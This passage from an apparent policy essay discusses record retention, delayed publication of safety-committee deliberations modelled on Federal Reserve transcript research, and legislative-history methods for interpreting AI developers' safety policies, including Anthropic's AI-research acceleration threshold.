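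On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states sent OpenAI an unusually explicit demand of this kind. Writing to Sam Altman, its chief executive, about the Hugging Face attack, they asked the company to keep all materials on any policy or procedure for making its model evaluations safe, and on any concerns or recommendations about additional safeguards. They warned that failing to do so could lead to penalties for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. The demand would probably cover old drafts of the Preparedness Framework that deal with testing, as well as chat messages in which someone asked for more monitoring and a colleague said no.

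Destroying such records can do more damage than their contents would have. If a company deliberately deletes electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron in 2001, as regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction the next year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were wrong, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business.

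Modern companies are more likely to lose chats. While the games company Epic was suing Google over its app store, Google let employees keep using chats that disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and Epic won.

The owner of a safety policy should ask the company's lawyers about legal holds before tidying a folder, and again before leaving the company. A hold can cover personal phones and notebooks as well as company systems. It doesn't require anyone to write new documents, and the company can still revise its policy as long as it keeps the old drafts. A hold lasts until the lawyers lift it, which may be years after everyone who first received the notice has left, so the policy's file should contain a copy of the notice.

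## Releasing records of deliberation after a delay

A company can keep its internal debates private but promise to publish them in a few years. Participants then know that outsiders will read what they said, but only after the immediate stakes have passed. Ideally, they prepare as if for an audience and still speak freely. The best evidence on whether this works comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose rate-setting committee, like a safety committee at an AI company, makes repeated judgement calls on uncertain evidence.

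### The Federal Reserve's schedule

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Only 12 of them vote at a time, but all of them join the discussion. The committee releases its record in stages:

- Soon after the meeting, it issues a short statement of its decision.
- After three weeks, it publishes minutes with the main arguments and the votes. The minutes summarise what people said without naming the speakers, as Fox Business' *Fed Releases Transcripts of 2012 Policy Meetings* explains.
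- After about five years, it publishes a nearly word-for-word transcript with names.

The Fed waits five years to release transcripts so that members can exchange views candidly, according to its *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*. The wait is often longer. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*, the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at once, on no fixed date, so some meetings stay private for six years.

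The transcripts contain much that the earlier documents leave out. The committee's statements typically sound unanimous, but the economist Gorodnichenko found from the transcripts that members hold different beliefs about how monetary policy affects the economy. *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) estimates that the final decision reflects the chair's preferred change in interest rates almost one-for-one, while other members' preferences have little effect. Someone joining an AI company's safety committee would benefit from knowing how much influence its chair has over decisions.

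The schedule doesn't cover the meetings the governors hold as a separate board. *Here Are the 30,000 Pages of Federal Reserve Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) presents minutes that its author had to obtain through a freedom-of-information request. An AI company would leave a similar gap if it released its safety committee's debates but not the chief executive's reasons.

### The 1993 disclosure

The Fed did not plan to publish transcripts. From the mid-1970s, its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed up the discussions and kept a copy.

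In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most committee members learned that copies of old transcripts existed. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, opposed releasing them. He had earlier warned Congress that if members had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and later formally extended the policy to new ones.

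This was a natural experiment, an accidental change that researchers can study almost as if they had arranged it. Until October 1993, nearly all members spoke as if nobody outside would read their words, but from November they could expect publication after five years. The change surprised them, and the committee did not make it in response to a problem with its debates.

### Less dissent

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether members became less willing to disagree after the disclosure. They compared how often members voiced disagreement with the chairman's proposal before and after it, using 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, all under Greenspan. They studied speech rather than votes because members who object in discussion often vote with the chairman anyway. Meade (2005) had counted 1,205 stated preferences on interest rates in the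 same period, and found that voting members disagreed 12% of the time and non-voting members 19%.

Members dissented less after 1993. *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), an earlier version of the study, reported this for both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about which way it was leaning for its next decision.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the effect over a longer period, 1970 to 2008. Before the disclosure, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was about 10 percentage points lower, adjusting for economic conditions. The rate among regional presidents fell by less than half as much.

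### More preparation

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because the economy also changed in the 1990s and the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore also compares newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them, so publication should affect them more.

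The study covered the 19 people who were members when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. It separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers, and used software that groups words into topics to measure what each person talked about. They also used the topics to estimate how likely each person was to dissent.

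The table shows the main results as percentages of the average before the disclosure. The last column shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed.

| Measure | Average change | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
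| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting, policy discussion | No clear change | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more. They cited more data and raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion. But in the policy discussion they asked fewer questions and stayed closer to their colleagues' topics.

The evidence that people talked less freely is stronger than the evidence that they hid dissent. The effect on dissent is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. It was also not significant when they applied their newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's measure.

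To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues tested whether other members later discussed the topics a member had raised. Newcomers had more influence after 1993, including on Greenspan at the next meeting. They concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, though they did not claim that monetary policy improved.

### What the studies mean for candour

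Neither study shows that transparency always harms candour. Both compare a five-year delay with expected secrecy, so they can't show what would happen if a committee published at once, or after two years. Both also cover a single committee with an unusually dominant chairman.

Members can also dissent less without being less honest. Iaryczower and colleagues built a statistical model of each member's skill, policy leanings and concern for reputation, and used it to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. With transparency, members did better in recessions and worse in booms. They did better overall, mainly because they suppressed their personal biases to look competent. This finding depends on the model being right about which policy was correct, which is hard to know even years later.

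A more worrying possibility is that the real arguments moved out of the meetings. Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed officials settle embarrassing disagreements beforehand or in private, and notes that governors cast only four of the 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013. Greenspan visited governors privately before meetings. But Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out the governors, who worked in the same building as the chairman, so private talks probably don't explain those results.

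An AI company could try to encourage members of its safety committee to prepare for meetings without encouraging them to conform. Each member could submit a page of written views before hearing the chair's, and the company could publish those pages after a delay. It could also keep a record of the open discussion for their successors, but publish it even later or only in summary.

Hansen and colleagues describe a custom at the Bank of England in which rate-setters debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after a delay of eight years.

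### Longer delays

Other institutions wait longer. As of 2017, the Bank of Japan released transcripts after 10 years and the European Central Bank planned to do so after 20. Britain has shortened the delay for most cabinet papers from 30 years to 20. American agencies can refuse freedom-of-information requests for records of their internal deliberations, but a 2016 law ended this protection for records at least 25 years old. Someone still has to request the records, and agencies can withhold them for other reasons, such as national security.

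These delays suit governments, which will still exist in 25 years and whose old disputes may involve living politicians or foreign allies. They would be far too long for a safety policy, whose thresholds may not last three years.

Another risk of waiting is that a participant who keeps the only copy of a record for decades has time to revise it. James Madison's notes are the fullest account of the debates at the secret 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution, but they were not published until 1840, four years after his death. Madison revised them before he died, and the historian Mary Bilder argued in *Madison's Hand* (2015) that the revisions were extensive.

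### A release schedule for one threshold decision

No major AI developer appears to have promised to publish its internal deliberations after a fixed delay. Anthropic marks the redactions in its public Risk Reports, but its policy doesn't set dates for lifting them. OpenAI promises to document its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning but doesn't promise to release it later. California and the EU require developers to keep some records for five or ten years, but these rules don't require them to publish the records afterward.

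Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an invented developer decides that a new model has not crossed its highest cybersecurity threshold. Five members of its safety committee agree and two dissent. The company could adopt this schedule on the same day:

| Date | Who gets access | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The policy's owner, and any successor from their first day | The full file: test results, drafts, members' written views, notes of the discussion, the vote and the chief executive's reasons |
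| 8 March 2027 | The board | The full file, with the dissenters' reasons at the front |
| 15 March 2027 | An outside reviewer | The full file, except anything the law forbids the company to share |
| 22 March 2027, or sooner if the law requires | Regulators | The decision, evidence, reasons and dissent, with the rest on request |
| 31 March 2027, or the model's release if that is sooner | The public | The decision, the main evidence and reasons, and the five-to-two vote, with a date or condition for lifting each redaction |
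| 1 March 2029 | The public | The written views and notes of the discussion, with labels such as "Member A" instead of most names |
| 1 March 2032 | The public | The remaining names, and any technical details that have become safe to publish |

The successor gets the full record immediately, because the delay exists to protect people from outside pressure and a successor needs the reasons to do the job. The board sees the record before the public does, so it can still intervene.

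If the first public version includes the vote, outsiders will know from the start that there was a disagreement they can read about in 2029. The company should also keep every record for longer than the longest delay. If it deleted its files after five years, it could destroy the notes just before they were due for release.

### One, two or five years

The delay should run from the final decision, not from each meeting. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 after discussions that, by Drake Thomas's account, lasted more than a year. If it had published the record of each discussion a year after it took place, the first would have come out while the policy was still being rewritten. Staff who expected that might have avoided writing down early ideas.

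If the delay had instead run from the February 2026 decision, each option would have had different advantages:

- **One year (February 2027).** Critics and regulators could use the record while the new policy was still fresh. But many of the participants would probably still be working together, and details of the company's security might still help a thief.
- **Two years (February 2028).** Most of the models under discussion would probably be obsolete, but legislators could still learn from the arguments. Some of the participants would have moved to rival companies, where frank remarks about former colleagues could embarrass them.
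- **Five years (February 2031).** Participants would have the most protection, but the record would mainly interest historians. On the same schedule, the debates behind the first RSP of September 2023 would come out in September 2028, two and a half years after Anthropic abandoned its central promise.

Two years is the best default delay for releasing the arguments, because AI companies revise their policies so quickly. Even at the Fed, where the work changes more slowly, former Fed economist Robert Hetzel wants transcripts published sooner to make the Federal Open Market Committee more accountable (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*).

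Names can be released later than arguments. Hansen and colleagues expect a five-year delay to affect members mainly through their reputations, so withholding names protects members more directly than withholding arguments. The first public version should still name the chief executive and anyone else who made the final decision. Junior staff could stay anonymous permanently if they wished.

Some details may still be dangerous after a delay. A description of a browser flaw becomes fairly harmless once the maker has fixed it and most people have updated their browsers, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may be just as useful to an attacker in 2032. The company should put such details in a separate annex so that they don't delay the release of the notes.

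Lawsuits make the release schedule harder to plan. A court can order a company to hand over records before their release date, but publishing them also gives them to people who haven't sued yet, so the company's lawyers will want to postpone any release during a case. A large developer might always have at least one case open, which could postpone release indefinitely. The schedule could allow a postponement only for passages that bear on a particular case, and only for a year at a time, with someone outside the company approving each extension.

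### Custodians

A promise to publish in 2032 is worth little if the company has failed or a rival has bought it by then. New leaders can also change a voluntary practice. In *Warsh's gamble*, Rugaber (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chair, quickly and sharply shortened the statement the Fed issues after each meeting.

The company can reduce these risks by depositing a copy with an outside custodian on the day of the decision. The agreement should give the custodian the right to publish on the agreed date, even if the company has closed or changed its mind. There are several candidates:

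- A university or national archive is likely to outlast the company and has experience with closed collections. It may not be secure enough for details that could help an attacker.
- An evaluator such as METR would understand the material and could judge whether a redaction was still necessary. But it depends on developers for access to their models, so it might hesitate to publish something embarrassing.
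- A regulator can protect sensitive files and has legal powers if the company resists. A new government might tell it to release the files early or not at all.
- A commercial escrow firm will follow its instructions exactly, but it can't judge whether a passage is still dangerous.

An archive seems best for the notes and written views, and a regulator for the dangerous annex. The company can publish a cryptographic hash of the full file on the day it deposits it. Readers in 2032 could then use the hash to confirm that nobody had since revised the record, as Madison revised his notes. The company should also publish a separate hash for each document, so that readers can still check the others if some are redacted.

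Custodians can't guarantee complete secrecy. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and assured them the recordings would stay closed until they died. In 2011, American prosecutors acting on a British request subpoenaed some of the recordings, and courts ordered the college to hand over part of the material. A custodian should explain this limit to the committee before its members rely on the delay.

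### Triggers other than time

Some events should bring the release forward. Once the company retires a model, the debate about its safeguards needs less protection. If the company replaces a threshold, whoever assesses the new one will want to know how the company applied the old one. A serious incident is the strongest reason for an early release, because investigators and legislators will need to know what the committee had considered. If the company closes, the custodian should publish the parts that are safe to release within a few months, before former staff become hard to find.

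A company could delay a triggering event that it controls, for instance by keeping an old model available to one customer. It might also be slow to call an incident serious. The custodian should therefore decide whether a trigger has occurred, and the dates in the schedule should remain deadlines for release.

Other circumstances could justify withholding a particular passage, for example if it describes a software flaw that the maker has not fixed. The custodian could review these passages once a year and publish a list of those it still withholds, with the reason for each.

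## Interpreting a policy from its record: lessons from legislative history

Someone will eventually have to apply a safety policy to a case its drafters didn't foresee, however carefully they wrote it. Lawyers have the same problem with statutes and treaties, and they disagree about how much weight to give drafts, committee reports and speeches when interpreting them. Their arguments apply fairly well to safety policies, except that a company usually interprets its own rules.

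### How lawyers use drafting records

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets an order for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty, if this shows that they agree on its meaning. Under Article 32, interpreters may then use the preparatory works, such as drafts and negotiating records, to confirm that meaning, or to settle it if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

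Until *Pepper v Hart* (1992), British courts refused to consult parliamentary debates when interpreting an act. Malvern College, a private school, let its teachers' sons attend for a fifth of the normal fees, and the teachers owed tax on the "cost" of this benefit. The tax authority wanted to use the average cost of educating a pupil, and the teachers the small extra cost of filling an empty place. A minister had told a parliamentary committee in 1976 that the tax would be based on the extra cost, and the House of Lords ruled for the teachers. It allowed courts to use a clear statement by a minister or other promoter of a bill if the act is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to absurdity.

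American courts that use legislative history usually rank it roughly like this:

1. Committee reports, especially from the joint committee that settles the final text
2. Statements by the bill's sponsors
3. Remarks by other members during debate
4. Statements made after the law passed, which the Supreme Court refused to use in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011)

Committee reports rank first among sources of legislative history because the committee studied the bill and other members could read its report before voting. In a passage from *People v. Morales* (2018) reproduced by Alexi, a California court explained that it is reasonable to infer that those who voted had read the report.

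California also has a leading case on which documents count as legislative history, the Court of Appeal's *Kaufman & Broad etc. v. Performance Plastering* (2005). The court looked for documents that reflect the view of the legislature as a whole, which excludes letters in the private files of a bill's author. Later decisions have cited the case with approval more than 80 times, according to Capitol Weekly. But judges are not entirely consistent. The state's Supreme Court has drawn on individual legislators' comments from committee files, according to another Capitol Weekly article.

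### The textualist objections

Textualists think judges should rely on the enacted words and give legislative history little or no weight. Their main argument is that legislators vote only on the text. In the United States, both houses must pass the same words, and the president must sign them or Congress must override a veto. If a judge enforces a sentence that appears only in a committee report, a few staff members have in effect made law without those steps. In 1982 Robert Dole, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, told another senator that he had neither written nor finished reading his committee's report on a tax bill. It is even less reasonable to expect the public to know what is in such reports.

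Textualists also doubt that a legislature has an intention to discover. Hundreds of members may vote for the same bill for different reasons, and some may accept a vague phrase only because they would have voted against a clear one. GMSR's *Divining Legislative Intent and Finding Statutory Meaning* (2016), an article by California appellate lawyers, concedes that legislators sometimes sidestep hard decisions and that their intent can be "something of a legal fiction". If the vague phrase was the compromise, a judge who uses the bill's purpose to make it precise gives one side something it failed to win.

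People who know that judges read the record will try to influence it. While the Supreme Court was considering whether a 2005 law had taken away its power to hear a Guantanamo prisoner's case, the government's side relied on a conversation between two senators in the official record. The Court noted in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) that the senators appeared to have inserted it after the debate. Judges can also choose only the parts of the record that support their view. Judge Harold Leventhal compared using legislative history to looking over a crowd and picking out your friends.

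### The purposivist replies

Purposivists, who want judges to choose the reading that best serves the legislature's purpose, reply that judges turn to the record mostly when the text doesn't settle the question. A judge who refuses to read the committee report on an ambiguous word still has to choose a meaning, and will choose it from a dictionary or from personal instinct. Dictionaries, like the record, offer enough options for a judge to pick one that supports a preferred reading.

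Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1992 that people routinely attribute purposes to groups. To take an invented example, a football team can intend to pass the ball even if some players aren't thinking about the play. Legislators also delegate, and in *Judging Statutes* (2014), Judge Robert Katzmann argued that they and their staff rely on committee reports to understand bills, so a judge who ignores the reports disregards how the legislature works.

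Purposivists argue that judges can discount planted remarks as weak evidence, as they can with any witness's testimony. The ranking of sources exists partly for this purpose, since it is harder to plant a remark in a committee report than in a speech to an empty chamber.

The reply about delegation depends on how much the people voting actually read. A writer in the National Law Review points out that California's legislators vote on thousands of bills a year and can't be expected to read all the analyses. The same doubt applies to a company board that receives a 40-page file the night before it approves a policy.

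### "Justification" in SB 53

California's SB 53 doesn't define the "justification" that developers must publish for a material change. The attorney general could consider it inadequate to publish only one sentence, such as "We have updated the baseline to reflect current tools."

The attorney general's best evidence is in the act itself. Legislators put their findings in its first section and voted on them with the rest of the act, so even a textualist can use them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, includes a finding that some developers' reporting is not "consistent and sufficient" and a statement of intent to create more transparency. A one-sentence justification does little to improve reporting or increase transparency.

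The developer would rely on what the legislature removed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill then required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail" and to publish their reasoning whenever they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Both requirements had been removed by September. In its analysis that month, the committee wrote that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and that it set no "particular standards for these disclosures".

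The attorney general could reply that these cuts affected other duties. The duty to justify changes appears in both versions in almost the same words, and the committee restated it each time without explanation. The attorney general probably has the better argument that one empty sentence is not enough, because the findings are part of the law. But nothing in this history supports demanding a detailed account of rejected options.

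### What differs in a company

In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and, with the chief executive, for proposing changes to the policy. The officer therefore comes much closer to being able to redraft the text than a judge, who can't redraft a statute they dislike.

The officer can therefore deal with an awkward sentence by amending it, which requires the board, the Trust, a new public version and a log entry, or by interpreting it, which requires none of these. This makes it tempting to interpret a sentence that should be amended, especially just before a launch. A strained reading is also harder to excuse than it would be in court, because Anthropic has shown that it can fix an unclear threshold in five weeks.

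Under a useful safeguard in a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the officer or the chief executive where the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", and would aim to clarify the ambiguity in the next update. Interpretations were therefore meant to be temporary. The footnote is missing from versions 3.1 and 3.4, although Anthropic has continued to clarify the policy in practice. The footnote would be worth restoring, with a requirement to write each interpretation down.

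Textualists doubt that a legislature has a shared intention, but this objection is weaker for a company's safety policy, because a handful of people draft it and one board approves it. If the board voted after reading a two-page memo, the memo is good evidence of what the board thought it was approving. Textualists also object that people can plant remarks in the record to influence later interpretation. This objection is stronger for a company, because the same company writes the rule, explains it and interprets it, and no opposing party can add a rival account.

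Contract law offers a partial remedy by letting courts read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A company could adopt a similar rule and apply the stricter reading of a real ambiguity until the board changes the text. This might occasionally trigger an expensive safeguard that nobody intended. The board could prevent that by meeting promptly to change the text, and it would then have to explain the change publicly.

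### An order of weight

The following order suits a company's safety policy. A lower source can settle a doubt about a higher one but can't contradict it.

| Rank | Source | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text in force that day, with its definitions and footnotes | Deciding every case it clearly covers | Drafters can't foresee everything |
| 2 | Official reasons that the board had before it voted | Choosing between readings that the text allows | They may omit awkward reasons, such as cost |
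| 3 | The log entry for that version | Finding out what the company thought it was changing | It is short and may play down a change |
| 4 | Earlier determinations | Finding out how staff have understood a word | Staff may have made them under pressure to launch |
| 5 | Personal accounts, including drafters' notes | Filling gaps in the official sources | Each gives one person's view |

A company's determinations deserve less weight than later practice does under a treaty. Treaty lawyers might rank them higher, since Article 31 puts later practice above the preparatory works, but that practice counts because all the parties agree on it. A company's determinations involve only one party, which often benefits from a lenient reading. A long series of consistent determinations still deserves more weight than a single one.

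Within each rank below the first, earlier evidence carries more weight than later evidence, and an explanation written after a dispute began carries the least. Holden Karnofsky's 2026 account is therefore weak evidence about the 2023 policy.

A company's explanations are also more reliable as evidence against it than for it. Lord Steyn, a British judge, took a similar view of *Pepper v Hart* in 2001, arguing that courts should use ministers' statements mainly to stop the government from going back on its assurances. If a company announces that a threshold covers a certain case, it shouldn't be able to cite an ambiguity in the policy later to argue that the case isn't covered.

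### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research is a good test of this order because the company has rewritten the threshold several times, in ways that affect what counts as crossing it.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. It estimated three average yearly gains for 2018 to 2024:

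- 4.2 times from more computing power
- 2.8 times from better algorithms
- 3 times from improvements made after the main training run, which was an informal guess

These multiply to about 35 times a year. A model would reach the threshold if it could cause two years of such progress in one year, which is 35 times 35, or roughly 1,000 times.

Version 2.1 kept these figures. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped them and asked whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI.

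Version 3.1 also has a footnote explaining "double the rate of progress". Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Growth of 18-fold, or twice 9, would be only about 16 months of normal progress.

The 81 in version 3.1 comes from an example rate of 9 times a year, which leaves out improvements made after training. With the same omission, the 2024 figures would give about 12 times a year, or about 138 times in two years. A newcomer who compared the 81 with the 1,000 in version 2.0 would therefore be wrong to conclude that Anthropic had made the threshold far easier to reach.

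### If AI only offsets a slowdown

Suppose progress has been ninefold a year. Then chips become scarce, and without AI's help the next year's progress would be only threefold. AI research tools make up the difference, so progress stays ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened, because a ninefold gain is two triplings in the year instead of one, but an outsider would see no acceleration.

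The table shows whether this would meet the threshold, assuming that 9 times a year was also the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

| Version | Baseline | Threshold met? | What a newcomer could learn from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Average pace of 2018–2024 | No | Anthropic feared progress too fast to evaluate, which supports "no". |
| 2.1 | The same | No | Anthropic had split the threshold into two levels. |
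| 3.0 | The same, without figures | Probably not | Nothing without following a link. |
| 3.1 | The pace expected without AI | Probably yes | There were "some substantive changes" to better reflect the drafters' intent. Anthropic identified neither the changes nor the intent. |
| 3.4 | The pace expected without AI, and also the fastest sustained pace seen without it | No | A direct answer, with a reason. |

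The answer for version 3.0 includes "probably" because of the word "could". A model that only offsets a slowdown this year might still be able to double progress in a normal year. Staff who read the threshold as being about researchers' productivity might also have answered yes.

Version 3.1 is uncertain for a different reason. It also required that a continuation of the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", and a sceptic could argue that a steady trend has no acceleration to increase.

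Suppose the question had reached the Responsible Scaling Officer on 1 June 2026, when version 3.3 was in force and Anthropic had logged no change to this threshold since version 3.1. The text supports answering yes, but the official reason beside it supports answering no, because the danger Anthropic described was AI improving so fast that every other threat develops very quickly. The log entry wouldn't help the officer decide, and the February determination on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned a lower threshold that no longer existed.

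A purposivist might stop at the official reason and answer no. Under the order of weight, the officer should answer yes, because the comparison with progress "in the absence of" AI is fairly clear and a reason can't override it. The ruling could be short:

> 1 June 2026. If AI doubles the pace of progress compared with what we would expect without it, the threshold is met even if the overall pace is steady. This follows from the definition, though it may not serve the threshold's purpose. I am asking the board to decide whether to change the text. Until it does, this reading applies.

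Anthropic changed the text in version 3.4 on 8 July. Progress now also has to be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models. In the example, that pace is 9 times a year, so the threshold is 81 times a year (9 × 9). Anthropic explained in the log that if a slowdown kept offsetting AI's contribution, there could be a strong argument that progress would continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

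This answer is reasonable but has a weakness. If the chip shortage ended and AI still doubled the pace, progress would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold a year without any new model. Anthropic partly covers this by counting the acceleration it expects as well as the acceleration it observes, but this works only if someone predicts the end of the shortage.

The July entry isn't good evidence of what the threshold meant in April. Anthropic wrote that the question had "come up in discussion", which suggests the drafters hadn't settled it before. A newcomer reviewing a decision from May 2026 should therefore use the April text, even if the drafters now say they would have answered differently.

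### When a clarification is an amendment

A revision clarifies a rule if it narrows the old text to one of the readings it fairly allowed, and amends the rule if it gives some case a result that the old text ruled out. Drafters can check which it does by applying both versions to a few hypothetical cases before the board votes.

Version 3.1 did both. Choosing the pace of capabilities over researchers' productivity was a clarification, because version 3.0 allowed either reading. Replacing the historical baseline was an amendment, because it probably changed the result for steady progress from no to yes. On its website, Anthropic described only the clarification. The log entry was more accurate, but it should have identified the change:

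> We now compare progress with the pace we would expect without AI, rather than with the pace of 2018–2024. Steady progress can therefore meet the threshold if AI is offsetting a slowdown.

Had the drafters needed to write that second sentence, they might have noticed in April the problem that they fixed in July.

Version 3.4 was also an amendment, and Anthropic properly wrote that it "revises" the threshold. But the log still omits a smaller change. Version 3.1 required only that continuing the trend "could lead to" greater acceleration, and version 3.4 replaced that phrase with "seems likely to lead to". A model for which greater acceleration was possible but unlikely could have met the old wording but would not meet the new one.

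Calling a change a "clarification" doesn't affect who approves it at Anthropic, because the board has to approve every revision. But board members and outside readers will probably spend less time on a change with that label, so drafters should use it only after they have tested imaginary cases and found that they come out the same way under every fair reading of the old text, or after they have listed the readings they are ruling out.
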